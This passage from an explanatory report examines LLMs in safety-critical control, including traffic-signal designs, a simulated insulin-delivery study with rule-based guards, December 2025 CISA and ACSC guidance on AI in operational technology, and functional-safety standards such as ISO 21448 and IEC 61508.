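Other designs use similar protections. The LLM in *SIGMA* (2026) translates a plain-language instruction, such as giving priority to ambulances, into a signal for a learned controller that can also run without the LLM. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, by Shi (2026), lets an LLM accept or adjust the choice made by a controller that uses a neural network's traffic forecasts. A filter then shortens a green phase that is too long, or restores the controller's choice if the LLM's advice breaks a rule. Shi labels the paper's results "illustrative" and says that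 real simulation outputs should replace them, so the paper provides no evidence that the design works.

LLMs may be least dependable in emergencies, when an operator would most want advice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) warns that LLM controllers are prone to invent facts in emergencies, which can substantially delay emergency vehicles.

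### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little lets glucose rise, and too much can make it dangerously low. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026), Lops, Ramdan and colleagues let a small language model influence the dose for simulated patients.

Every three minutes, a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes an insulin rate. The language model, Falcon-RW-1B, recommends a dose, which the software spreads over 15 minutes. If the learned controller's possible actions vary widely, the final rate is

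0.4 × (controller's rate) + 0.6 × (language model's rate).

If they vary moderately, the software takes the average. If they vary little and the two proposals almost agree, it uses the controller's rate alone.

A rule-based guard applies the final limits to the insulin rate. It stops insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, caps the rate tightly from 90 to 110, and limits each change to 0.03 units per minute. Suppose glucose is 145, the controller proposes 0.05 units per minute but its output varies widely, and the language model recommends 2.3 units, or 0.153 per minute. Blending the two rates gives 0.112, but if the previous rate was 0.05, the guard limits the new one to 0.08.

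Ten virtual adults each went through 20 simulated days.

| Controller | Time in target range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Insulin per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID), default settings | 59.2% | 22.7% | 20.7 units |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 5.3% | 49.6 units |
| Reinforcement learning with language model | 86.0% | 2.4% | 56.9 units |

The improvement is large, but it tells us little about a language model's medical judgement. Lops and colleagues trained Falcon on synthetic examples in which the correct dose was

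0.05 × (glucose − 100) + random noise,

with negative doses set to zero. The prompts also mentioned meals and the time of day, but neither affected this answer. The obvious comparison would be the same blend with the formula itself in place of the language model. Lops and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from giving more insulin.

The average also doesn't show that one virtual adult did worse with the language model, spending 11.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL (about 2.7 hours a day), compared with 0.3% with reinforcement learning alone. The guard could not prevent this by stopping insulin below 90 mg/dL, because insulin already in the body continues to lower glucose. A reliable guard would have to account for effects that continue after it intervenes.

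### The guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on using AI in *operational technology*, its term for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and water works. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK joined them in publishing it. The agencies advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because, they write, AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

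The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard division of industrial networks into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Early warning of equipment faults |
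| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows and analyse data |

LLMs typically operate at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models. An LLM action selector would operate at level 2 or 3 and send commands to level 1, much closer to the equipment than LLMs typically are. The table describes typical and potential uses but does not prohibit others.

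The practical advice resembles runtime assurance in several ways. Operators should define when the plant stops relying on AI, for instance when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold, and make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control. They should log the AI's inputs and outputs, test it away from the live plant first, and prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection into it.

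CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Operators therefore need to practice manual control regularly. They also need enough time to take over, as a rover team has. A car travelling at 30 m/s with 1.5 seconds of margin doesn't allow that time.

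The guidance is voluntary and does not create or override any legal requirements. Its examples of operational technology include systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic, so it clearly covers traffic signals. It mentions autonomous driving as an example of machine learning, not of operational technology.

### What functional-safety standards cover

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly. Each of the main standards covers a different part of the problem.

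- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems.
- ISO 26262 adapts it to cars and deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed processor.
- ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles.
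- ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report on functional safety and AI in general.

An LLM that mistakes a block of concrete for a cardboard box may be running exactly as its developers intended. That hazard falls mainly under ISO 21448, and certifying the computer the model runs on does not address it. Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system DriveOS 6.0 conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262. That conformance is useful for a backup controller that has to run on time, but it is not evidence that a driving model will choose well.

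IEC 61508 also classifies safety functions by how often the plant needs them. A "low-demand" function is needed no more than once a year. If a protective system fails 1% of the times it is needed, then with one demand a year it fails about once a century. If an LLM makes one dangerous proposal a day that only this system can stop, the system fails three or four times a year. An engineer who adds an LLM to an existing plant therefore cannot assume that the plant's unaltered protection is still adequate.

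CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international technical standards for AI are written broadly for information technology, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure. The AI standards they list concern cybersecurity, so an operator can follow them and still have no established way to show that an LLM's choices are safe.

### Whether a filtered selector makes a safety decision

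The guidance does not define "safety decision", so whether an LLM behind a rule layer makes such decisions depends on how broadly one reads the term. A narrow reading covers only decisions by the component that can stop or override a dangerous action, which is the rule layer, whereas a broad reading covers any choice that could lead to an injury, including most choices of lane.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that is outside it but can still affect it indirectly. A filtered selector usually belongs to the second group, because its proposals determine how often the rule layer has to act and how much margin remains when it does.

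A practical test is to assume the model always gives the worst answer the rules permit, and ask whether someone could get hurt.

| The model's choice | Worst permitted answer | Does safety depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four controllers runs a domestic heat pump | An uncomfortable house and a higher bill | Normally no |
| FASTER or IDLE with an object 120 m ahead | FASTER, after which the car can still stop | No, if the distance and brakes are as assumed |
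| Whether to enter a lane that an officer has closed | The car enters it | Yes, because no rule covers the officer |
| Which reachable roof a drone lands on | A roof full of people | Yes, unless another system excludes that roof |
| How long slow pedestrians have to cross | The light changes while someone is still crossing | Yes |

The same model can make a safety decision in one situation and not in the next, depending on what the rules cover. Semantic hazards are the main reason for adding an LLM, but usually nobody has written a rule for them, leaving the safety decision to the model.

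Using the model only to add restrictions helps if the machine was acceptably safe without it. In that case, the hint in Waymo's example to avoid the burning vehicle is an extra layer of protection. But if the company's safety case relies on the hint to keep the car away from fires, missing the hint means a safety function has failed. The agencies advise that an LLM should almost certainly not have that role in operational technology.
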